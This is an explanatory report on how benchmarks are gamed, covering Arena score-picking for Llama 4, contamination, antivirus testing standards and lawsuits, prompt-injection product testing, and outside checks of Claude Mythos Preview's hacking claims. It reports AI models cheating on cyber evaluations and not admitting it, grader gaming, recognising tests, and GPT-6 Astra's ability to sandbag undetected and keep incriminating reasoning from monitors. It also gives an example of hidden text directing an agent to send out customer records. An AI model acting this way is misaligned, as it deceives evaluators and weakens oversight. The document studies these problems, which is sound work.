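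Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but the admission also reflected poorly on a company where he had worked for more than a decade.

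Outsiders could check Meta's score because the company had published the standard model for anyone to run. When a company doesn't publish a model, testers may get the wrong version even if the company doesn't mean to deceive them. Claude Mythos Preview's scores came from two different checkpoints, for example, and a configuration problem affected outside testing of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

### Choosing the best of many private results

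Meta had also tested many other versions before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million Arena contests involving 243 models. They identified 27 anonymous Meta models on the main ranking in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that work with images. Google had 10 on the main ranking. A company could see how each private version scored and release only the best. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, a competing AI company whose models were on the site.

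Picking the highest score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. Suppose a company submits the same model several times, and the random errors in its scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation measures the typical size of those errors. On average, the best of two scores will be 0.56 standard deviations above the model's true score. The best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, and the best of 27 about 2.

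Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to ordinary statistical noise because the margins overlap. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise by submitting many versions and publishing only the best-scoring one.

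The size of the advantage is less certain. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points, which implies winning only 53% of contests against an equally good model. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release. Simulations by Singh and colleagues produced larger gains, but LMArena argued that these depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the scores would vary.

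Private versions usually differ, so a company can gain more than it would by luck alone. When Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. LMArena sees no harm in testing several versions, since helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. It also said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. LMArena's initial reply disappointed Willison because it didn't address the choice of one score from dozens. Llama 4 gives good reason to worry that the version voters like best may not be the most useful one.

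Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and capping private versions, perhaps at three at a time. LMArena promised the milder step of marking a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

### Answers in the training data

Developers can also collect the requests that Arena visitors send to their models and use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by an AI model, so the result is weak evidence of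 how real people would vote.

Those models were trained on similar questions. Contamination is a more serious problem, in which the benchmark's own questions or answers get into the training data. A language model learns by predicting its training text, so if that text includes a test question and its solution, the model may later reproduce the solution without being able to work it out.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random 20%. It gets full marks on the memorised tasks and solves 60% of the others, so it scores 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%. A model that has memorised no answers and can solve 65% is better but ranks lower. In general, with a true success rate p and a memorised share c, the score is c + (1 − c)p. The formula assumes that the model recalls every leaked answer, so it gives an upper estimate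 of how much memorisation inflates the score.

Companies can train a model on test material deliberately or without noticing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Developers may collect a benchmark's files along with the rest of the web, or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. Questions similar to the benchmark's can also enter the smaller datasets used to teach a model to follow instructions. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrased test material.

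OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, each taken from a public project that had already published the fix. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

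The benchmark also favored models that remembered the original repairs, because some of its automatic checks required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as the name of a particular function. An honest solution without those details could fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them drew on the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other companies do the same.

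Contamination has continued to spread. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, can reproduce complete test questions and answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowers some models' scores and changes their ranking.

Hacking exercises are also vulnerable. Organisers of capture-the-flag contests often publish their tasks, and participants write up the solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) points out that benchmarks reuse these old tasks, and proposes testing models in live contests, before solutions exist. OpenAI's new set of browser flaws for Astra was a similar remedy. But new tasks don't stay new for long, so earlier and later models often have to take different tests, which makes progress harder to measure.

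### Models that cheat or recognise a test

AI models can look up the answers during a test, which antivirus products don't do. CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations and now distinguishes two kinds of cheating. "Solution contamination" is when a model gets information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming" is when it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

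On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for the other models it checked. These cases would not change the scores much, and cutting off internet access should prevent them.

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. Even if the developer has done nothing dishonest, a tester who checks only the final answer could credit a model with an ability it hasn't shown.

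A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tencent's product could recognise a test only because someone at Tencent had given it a list of file names, which AV-TEST could find and defeat. A language model can infer from the wording or setting that a task is artificial without anyone having programmed it to do so, so there may be no list for an investigator to find.

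A test result can still be accurate if the model recognises that it is being tested. The result becomes misleading if the model deliberately does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. An antivirus vendor would gain nothing from a product that did this, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could lead even an honest AI company to release a model with too few safeguards.

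OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which summarises the model's system card, reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. These monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can hide poor performance, not that it does so unprompted. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Those results are reassuring, but a model that can recognise tests might behave better than usual during them.

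A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, can fail a test it could have passed, but it can't fake a working exploit. Sandbagging is therefore one more reason to trust failures less than successes. Nothing published suggests that Astra held back on Irregular's hardest challenges, but reading its reasoning would not be enough to rule this out. OpenAI says it needs auditing methods that go beyond the model's written reasoning.

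## Who sets the rules of a security test, and can a vendor refuse it?

The laboratories that caught Qihoo and Tencent could punish them only by withdrawing their own awards. AMTSO, the joint body of vendors and testers, writes the industry's common rules for tests, but nobody has to follow them. Some vendors have gone to court over a test they disliked, and others have stopped taking part.

### Testers and vendors in one organisation

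The idea for AMTSO came out of a workshop in Reykjavik in May 2007. More than 40 security technologists and testers later met in Bilbao to settle its charter, according to Security Today's *Security Software Industry Takes Steps To Form Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008). They worried that products had changed faster than the tests.

AMTSO adopted nine principles in October 2008 and added a tenth in 2018. Under the current text, *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), tests must not endanger the public. Testers should be unbiased and reasonably open, check their samples, and use enough of them for the results to be statistically valid. The method must suit the purpose of the test, and the conclusions must follow from the results.

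Under the more specific guidelines that accompany the principles, a vendor may pay for a test, but the tester should disclose the payment. Readers should also be able to find out how the tester obtained the product and which version and settings it used. The tenth principle requires everyone involved to act in good faith, and AMTSO gives cheating in tests as an example of a breach.

eWeek called the first version "a much-needed first step", though it lacked step-by-step instructions for running a test. Other observers were more suspicious, because many of the organisation's members were companies whose products the testers were judging. The journalist Kevin Townsend asked whether AMTSO was just the industry looking after itself. "Yes, at least in part", replied the security researcher David Harley, in *Anti-Malware Testing*, since bad results cost a vendor sales.

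Harley still thought the arrangement was worth defending because vendors know a great deal about malware and good tests help them improve their products. He agreed that it would be inappropriate for vendors to approve or criticise tests of their own products if AMTSO were a standards body like ISO, which publishes international technical standards. He also conceded that AMTSO's fees kept out most ordinary users.

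Another defender, the blogger Kurt Wismer (2010), argued in *i see a standards organization* that AMTSO's standards were ideals for testers to work towards. He thought it was right that AMTSO could not enforce them, because nobody wanted vendors making rules for testers. AMTSO also reviewed individual tests on request, and any reviewer who worked for the company that had complained had to step aside. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the remaining reviewers might have worked for other vendors, which also benefit when a harsh test loses credibility.

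An early AMTSO review shows why testers might worry. In September 2009, NSS Labs, an American testing company, published a test of how well products stopped malware that users had been tricked into installing. It advised buyers not to shortlist or renew any product that earned its "caution" rating. Kokavcova (2010), an analyst at the antivirus vendor ESET, reported that AMTSO's reviewers concluded in March 2010 that the test broke two of the nine principles. The products had other layers of protection that NSS Labs had not tested, so the advice went beyond the evidence.

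That criticism was sound, but Kokavcova left out some context. According to Wismer, the review also described the test as better than most, and AMTSO members called the faults minor. The reviewers had not checked the malware samples, so they could not tell whether the scores were right. NSS Labs was no longer an AMTSO member by then, though it later rejoined. ESET's own blog, WeLiveSecurity (2012), admitted two years later that AMTSO had "a serious credibility problem".

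### What the 2018 Standard requires

The principles described a good test but not the obligations testers and vendors had to each other. AMTSO's members adopted more detailed rules in May 2018. The account below follows version 1.2 of these rules, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). Testers have since moved to version 1.3, which SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) cites.

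A tester first writes a test plan that covers the purpose of the test, the kinds of threat, the method and scoring, the policy on product versions and settings, and where the samples come from. The tester must notify every vendor whose product it may include between two months and five business days before the test starts. It can write to the vendors directly or post the plan on AMTSO's website, which counts as notice even if a vendor never sees it.

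Each vendor then chooses whether to become a "participant". A participant must tell the tester about any important difference between the product under test and the one customers get, as there was with Qihoo's product. It must also disclose features that could distort a test, including any that treat files differently because of names that testers are known to use. Tencent's product had such a feature. The participant signs a statement that it has made these disclosures. In return, it can check how the tester has configured its product and publish comments on the results on AMTSO's website. The tester cannot charge extra for participant status.

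These disclosures depend on the vendor's honesty, and the vendor can ask the tester to keep some of them confidential. This confidentiality is a serious limitation because customers do not see private declarations, such as the one Qihoo said it had made.

A tester may still test a vendor's product if the vendor declines to participate. The vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester may refuse unless the test plan offers a way to opt out. AMTSO calls vendors tested without participating "included". They can comment only on why they chose not to participate, not on their results. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists two participants and six included vendors for one test of business products.

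Vendors must not change their products to influence the test while it is running, although ordinary updates are allowed. Testers must treat all the products equally and cannot show the samples to some vendors beforehand. They must also follow up on results that look like a malfunction. For example, if a product's detection rate falls from 90% one month to zero the next, the tester should try to contact the vendor before declaring the product defective.

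The tester can then let vendors see the evidence and dispute the results, but the Standard does not require this. It allows the tester to offer disputes only to participants or to clients who pay for extra services. If two equally good products each lose five points because of corrupted samples, and only one vendor can dispute its result, that vendor's product could finish five points ahead. To address this, the Standard requires the report to clearly mark which vendors had no access to the dispute process. AMTSO offers arbitration when a tester and a vendor cannot agree on what evidence the tester should provide.

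After the test, the tester publishes a report that covers its funding, conflicts of interest and how it obtained the products. AMTSO collects comments from the vendors and checks whether the tester followed the Standard. The tester can reply once to each comment. In its compliance report on an earlier MRG Effitas test, AMTSO (2025) checked, among other things, whether the test report named the products and their versions, referred to the test plan, gave the dates and scores, and linked to AMTSO's website.

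AMTSO commits to finishing this check within two business days of the end of the comment period, which is enough time to review documents but not to repeat an experiment. The Standard also includes a notice that it does not "assure the accuracy of test results". A laboratory could announce a test of protection against old viruses, carry it out as planned and receive AMTSO's confirmation, even though readers could learn little from the scores about protection against current attacks.

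SE Labs, a British testing company, acknowledges that "a poor test could still comply with the AMTSO Standard", but argues that readers could at least see how the laboratory ran it. The admission carries some weight because Simon Edwards, who heads SE Labs, helped write the Standard and had chaired AMTSO's board.

### A tester that AMTSO faulted

In the spring of 2018, shortly before adopting the Standard, AMTSO tried out the draft on a published test of business products. AMTSO said that the tester, which it did not name, had cooperated with the review.

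The reviewers found that the tester had not properly notified all the vendors, which put some products at a significant disadvantage. Only some vendors had been able to dispute their results, and neither the report nor its summary graphs made this clear. The reviewers also objected to a rankings chart that marked an untested vendor with a red arrow. A reader who skipped the explanation could easily think the vendor's product had done badly.

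AMTSO concluded that the report would have been more accurate if the tester had followed the draft, but its findings do not quite establish this. They show that the tester gave vendors unequal chances to correct mistakes, but AMTSO's statement does not identify any wrong score. AMTSO also had a reason to emphasise the benefits, since it said that such reviews could help demonstrate the Standard's usefulness. It withheld the tester's name, so readers could not compare the criticism with the original report.

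The makeup of the group that wrote the Standard partly supports the complaint that vendors dominate AMTSO. Of the 15 people listed for the 2019 version, 10 worked for security vendors and two for testing laboratories. Even so, the Standard does not give vendors a right to refuse a test, and AMTSO promises to support testers' right to obtain and test any anti-malware product.

### Can a licence forbid reviews?

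Some vendors have tried to make customers get permission before publishing reviews. In the late 1990s, Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, printed extra "rules and regulations" on its disks and download page. One was that customers "will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent".

In July 1999, the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls, which are programs that filter network traffic. Network Associates had refused permission to review its Gauntlet firewall, but the magazine reviewed it anyway. Gauntlet did badly, and the company protested, quoting its rule that reviews needed its permission. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and took the company to court.

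In January 2003, Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled that the wording of Network Associates' ban on reviews was deceptive (FindLaw, *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*). The licence agreement inside the box did not mention the ban and stated that it was the complete agreement. She reasoned that a customer who read both the ban and the licence might think the ban came from the law or some outside authority. The attorney general had no evidence that any customer had been misled, but New York law required only that the wording could deceive people.

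Shafer permanently banned the clause and ordered Network Associates to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before using any other language that restricted reviews. She postponed a decision on penalties until the company reported how many copies it had sold with the clause. Spitzer had asked for 50 cents a copy. A DWW news item (2003) reported that the company planned to appeal.

This was a narrow victory for reviewers, because the court objected to a misleading ban and did not decide whether a vendor could enforce one written plainly into the contract. Network Associates had argued that such terms were normal in the software industry, and produced other companies' licences as evidence. The US Congress went further in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that restrict customers' ability to assess a product's performance. A judge in Delaware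 cited the new law a few months later, when CrowdStrike tried to stop a test from being published.

### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security product for business computers. In April 2016 it hired NSS Labs to test Falcon privately, but was unhappy with the accuracy of the work, even after NSS Labs tested it further. NSS Labs then said it also planned a public test. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS Labs obtained the software through a reseller called Constellation. CrowdStrike's terms prohibited customers from letting third parties use Falcon and from carrying out a "competitive analysis" of it. CrowdStrike called the purchase a "sham transaction", according to CyberScoop.

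On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a court to block a report that NSS Labs planned to present at a major security conference starting four days later. The report ranked CrowdStrike's Falcon 12th out of 13 products and rated it "caution", according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication of NSS Labs' report. The judge saw no sign that NSS Labs had used confidential information from the private tests. The report also revealed no trade secrets, because NSS Labs had only measured how Falcon responded to attacks and had not described how it worked internally. Even if Constellation had broken its contract by sharing the software, blocking the report would not undo the breach.

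The judge also considered who would suffer more from a wrong decision. CrowdStrike could publicly challenge a bad test, but a testing company could hardly survive if vendors could halt a report whenever they questioned its methods. Even a temporary ban might make the results worthless, since products change quickly. The judge thought the public would benefit from an open argument about the test, because people would learn how far to trust NSS Labs.

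In May 2019, NSS Labs retracted its test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon under a confidential settlement, as Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* adds that the agreement ended all the lawsuits between the two companies. NSS Labs also apologised and admitted that the results were incomplete.

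The judge had ruled within days, without full evidence, and had assumed that the data were "likely true". That assumption turned out to be too generous, and buyers had been able to rely on the report for two years. The retraction is strong evidence that the test was flawed, although NSS Labs made it as part of a deal that also freed the company from a lawsuit. It doesn't show how good Falcon was in 2017.

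Soon after the 2017 conference, AMTSO took a position on such disputes in a statement reproduced by Sophos (2017). It supported testers' right to test any available product, but considered a test unfair if the vendor had no chance to comment on the approach or check its product's configuration. By that standard, CrowdStrike could not veto the test, but NSS Labs had to give it that chance.

### NSS Labs' case against AMTSO

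NSS Labs filed its own lawsuit on 18 September 2018, accusing AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET of breaking American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from conspiring to restrict trade. NSS Labs was still one of AMTSO's 51 members at the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*, and an NSS employee had helped write an earlier version of the Standard.

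The Standard was voluntary, but NSS Labs alleged that vendors had made it compulsory in practice by refusing to work with laboratories that rejected it. Competition Policy International describes a further allegation that vendors had threatened to withhold business from testers who voted against the Standard. If true, this would undermine the defence that AMTSO's rules are harmless because nobody has to follow them. A laboratory that depends on vendors for fees and software may not feel free to ignore a rule they insist on.

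CrowdStrike left the case when it settled with NSS Labs. In August 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS Labs to revise it. According to SearchSecurity, the judge found that NSS Labs had not shown that ESET and AMTSO took part in the alleged conspiracy, or how the conspiracy damaged the market as a whole, which an antitrust claim requires.

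NSS Labs filed an amended lawsuit in September, according to MLex's *NSS Labs files amended lawsuit against Symantec, others* (2019). The defendants again asked the court to dismiss it. On 3 December, NSS Labs (2019) announced that it was dropping the case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again. AMTSO then tried to recover its legal costs, but a judge refused in April 2020, according to Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al*.

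No court therefore decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott. The dismissal shows only that the first complaint was legally inadequate.

### Leaving a test instead

A vendor can avoid a test that depends on its cooperation by declining to take part, without any legal action. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tests how business security products cope with the techniques of known attackers. Its ATT&CK Evaluations long had a reputation as the best independent test of their kind, but vendors have been leaving. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 30 vendors took part in the main evaluation in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced that they were pulling out of the 2025 round.

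Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, suggested that the test itself was partly responsible. MITRE tried to make it harder each year so that vendors would improve their products, both while preparing and after getting their results. "Sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right", Clancy said in September 2025.

A year later, SE Labs announced a rival programme called PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos were among the first to join, and all of them had taken part in MITRE's evaluations. SE Labs' staff imitate known criminal and state-backed groups and follow each attack from beginning to end, recording whether a product detected it, stopped it or let it continue. Testing began in July 2026, and SE Labs plans to publish the results in January 2027.

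SE Labs offers vendors an early look at their results so that they can find and fix weaknesses. It also promises that, before publication, it will show its evidence to Gartner and Forrester, which advise businesses on technology. A vendor could reasonably value both the early warning and a favourable result that outside analysts have examined, which it could use in sales.

A less flattering explanation is that vendors want an easier test. A company that can choose its test has reason to pick one it expects to do well on. Palo Alto Networks left MITRE's evaluation in a year when MITRE conceded it might have made the test too hard, and joined PIVOT the following year. This doesn't prove that the company was avoiding a bad result, because a test can be too hard to be useful. Until SE Labs publishes its results, there is also little basis for calling PIVOT the easier test.

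When vendors leave MITRE's evaluations, the remaining results become less useful. A buyer can compare the 11 products in the 2025 evaluation with one another but not with those of vendors that stayed out. If the vendors that expect to do worst are the most likely to leave, the average score will rise even if no product improves. NSS Labs could get around CrowdStrike's refusal by obtaining its product through a reseller, but testers of frontier models usually don't have that option.

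### Rules for products that protect AI agents

AMTSO has also begun to write guidance for AI, though for a different kind of claim. Its AI Security Working Group completed a draft of the *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) on 18 June 2026. AMTSO (2026) invited public comments on the draft until 20 July, and AMTSO's *Documents* records that it adopted the guidelines on 2 September. The details here come from the June draft.

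An AI agent is a system that lets a model take actions, such as reading email, searching a database or running commands. Attackers can try to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an attacker might add invisible text to a document, instructing the agent to send customer records to an outside address. Several companies sell products meant to detect or block such attacks, and the guidelines cover how to test those products.

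The draft recommends that testers first run each attack with the security product switched off. If the agent doesn't send the records even then, the attack doesn't work and the product should not lose marks for missing it. Ideally, testers repeat this check after the test, in case a model update has changed how the agent behaves.

If an attack fails with the product switched on, the tester has to work out what stopped it. The model may have refused the hidden instruction on its own, which the draft treats as a separate outcome that earns the product no credit. Otherwise a vendor could improve its score by pairing a weak product with a cautious model. If the product intervenes, it can get full credit at any stage before the harm occurs. Blocking the outgoing message counts even if the product missed the hidden text. Detecting the attack after the records have been sent counts as detection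 but not prevention.

AI agents are harder to test than stored files because the same agent may obey a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. The draft therefore recommends repeating scenarios where this variation matters and reporting how often each outcome occurred. It also recommends measuring false positives separately, using legitimate work that looks risky, such as an authorised database export.

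The guidelines are for testing products that defend AI agents, not a model's own hacking ability. A laboratory could follow them fully without learning whether the model inside an agent can find a zero-day or write an exploit. The draft also excludes "jailbreak resistance as a standalone model property", so it offers no method for checking an AI company's claims about its safeguards. Its 14 named contributors include people from antivirus vendors and testing laboratories, but nobody listed as working for a developer of frontier models.

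## How far did outsiders confirm Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the industry had no standard for testing a model's hacking ability. Over the following months, a government institute, academic researchers and the maintainers of well-known software each checked parts of the company's claims in their own way. Their findings support Anthropic's claims about writing exploits more firmly than its claims about finding flaws.

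### What Anthropic claimed, and who could check it

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Finding and exploiting are separate abilities, because turning a known vulnerability into a working attack can be much harder than finding it, and is sometimes impossible.

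Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that automated tools had tested millions of times.

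*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes how the team used the model to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote reports. A final copy assessed whether each reported flaw was real and important.

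Contractors paid by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this rate held, the remaining findings would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent the most serious-looking reports to reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample and the rate could differ for the rest.

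The clearest evidence that Mythos Preview can write exploits came from a test on Firefox, where it turned flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript into working exploits 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

Details in Anthropic's system card for the model make the number less dramatic. The test ran the JavaScript component without the sandbox and other defences that surround it in a real browser. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever flaw the model had been told to start with. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models, and in total it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. The 181 successes therefore show how reliably the model could exploit a few flaws.

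Few outsiders could repeat any of this because Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Project Glasswing gave access to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The programme later grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic moved the programme's members into a broader access scheme for approved security professionals.

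### AISI's tests

AISI, the British government's testing institute, had access before the launch and had no security product to sell. AISI wrote in its first report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that Mythos Preview solved expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges 73% of the time. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025.

AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the network has around 20 computers and that the model starts without any passwords. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,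 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers that come first, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Scores were still rising at that limit, so a higher one would probably have helped. However, nobody was defending either network, which made the attacks easier than many real ones.

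Anthropic's system card describes very similar results from unnamed outside testers, who also saw an early version complete an attack on a company network but fail on an industrial one. These testers may well have been AISI, so the two accounts should not count as separate confirmations. The card also reports that the model found no new way to break out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, a failure that AISI's report leaves out.

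Soon afterwards AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert CTFs and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. It does not explain why the Mythos Preview score is lower than the 73% AISI had published in April.

The published percentages are consistent with 21 tasks that each model tried five times. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 62–79% for GPT-5.5 and 59–77% for Mythos Preview. The true uncertainty is larger, because five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Both models scored well above GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

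GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder concluded that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict its model, and noted that critics suspected the real reason was a shortage of computing power. But AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported results for a newer checkpoint and an updated figure for GPT-5.5.

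| Attempts that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% interval is about 11–60% for three successes and 31–83% for six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts at "The Last Ones" would still split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" also suggest that the newer checkpoint was stronger, so it probably was, but these results alone don't show by how much.

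The tasks in AISI's other measure were too easy. This measure estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February, AISI had estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted.

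How much better is unclear. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few human completion times for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit. With so few failures, AISI could roughly estimate the models' minimum ability but could not set a useful upper limit.

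### Harder tests of exploit writing

Two academic benchmarks that appeared after the launch showed clearer differences between the models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both.

ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. A model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that later fixed it, and has to write an exploit. A program then checks which of 16 abilities the exploit achieves. The hardest is running any code the attacker chooses in the V8 process, which in a real browser would mean taking over a whole tab. Mythos Preview achieved this for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model achieved it with the same tools, although one did for two flaws with proprietary tools.

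ExploitGym, led by university researchers, is larger, with 898 flaws in three kinds of target, including browsers and the core of the Linux operating system. In the main test, each model had two hours per flaw, with some standard defences turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 in 15. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, so 157 is about a quarter of the possible total.

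Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym itself. It then gave the ExploitBench results and full transcripts to that benchmark's makers, who verified them. Cheng and colleagues mention no such check for ExploitGym, which researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped create.

All these flaws were public, so the model might have remembered some of the solutions. But Seunghyun Lee, one of the makers of ExploitBench, describes a case that memory may not explain. Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another expert, and that they had dismissed as too complicated. Lee says nothing about the technique was public. This is only one exploit, but Lee knew the subject well enough to recognise the plan and didn't work for Anthropic.

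### Why early comparisons with GPT-5.5 misled

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Its method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI then compared each model's score with the upward trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

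Earlier comparisons had made the two models look equal because they used either the early checkpoint or nearly saturated benchmarks. On Cybench, for example, Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts.

Some benchmarks saturate at scores well below 100%. CyberGym asks models to reproduce known flaws from written descriptions, and Epoch AI found about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. Epoch therefore treated 95% as the maximum score, but suspected the true maximum was lower.

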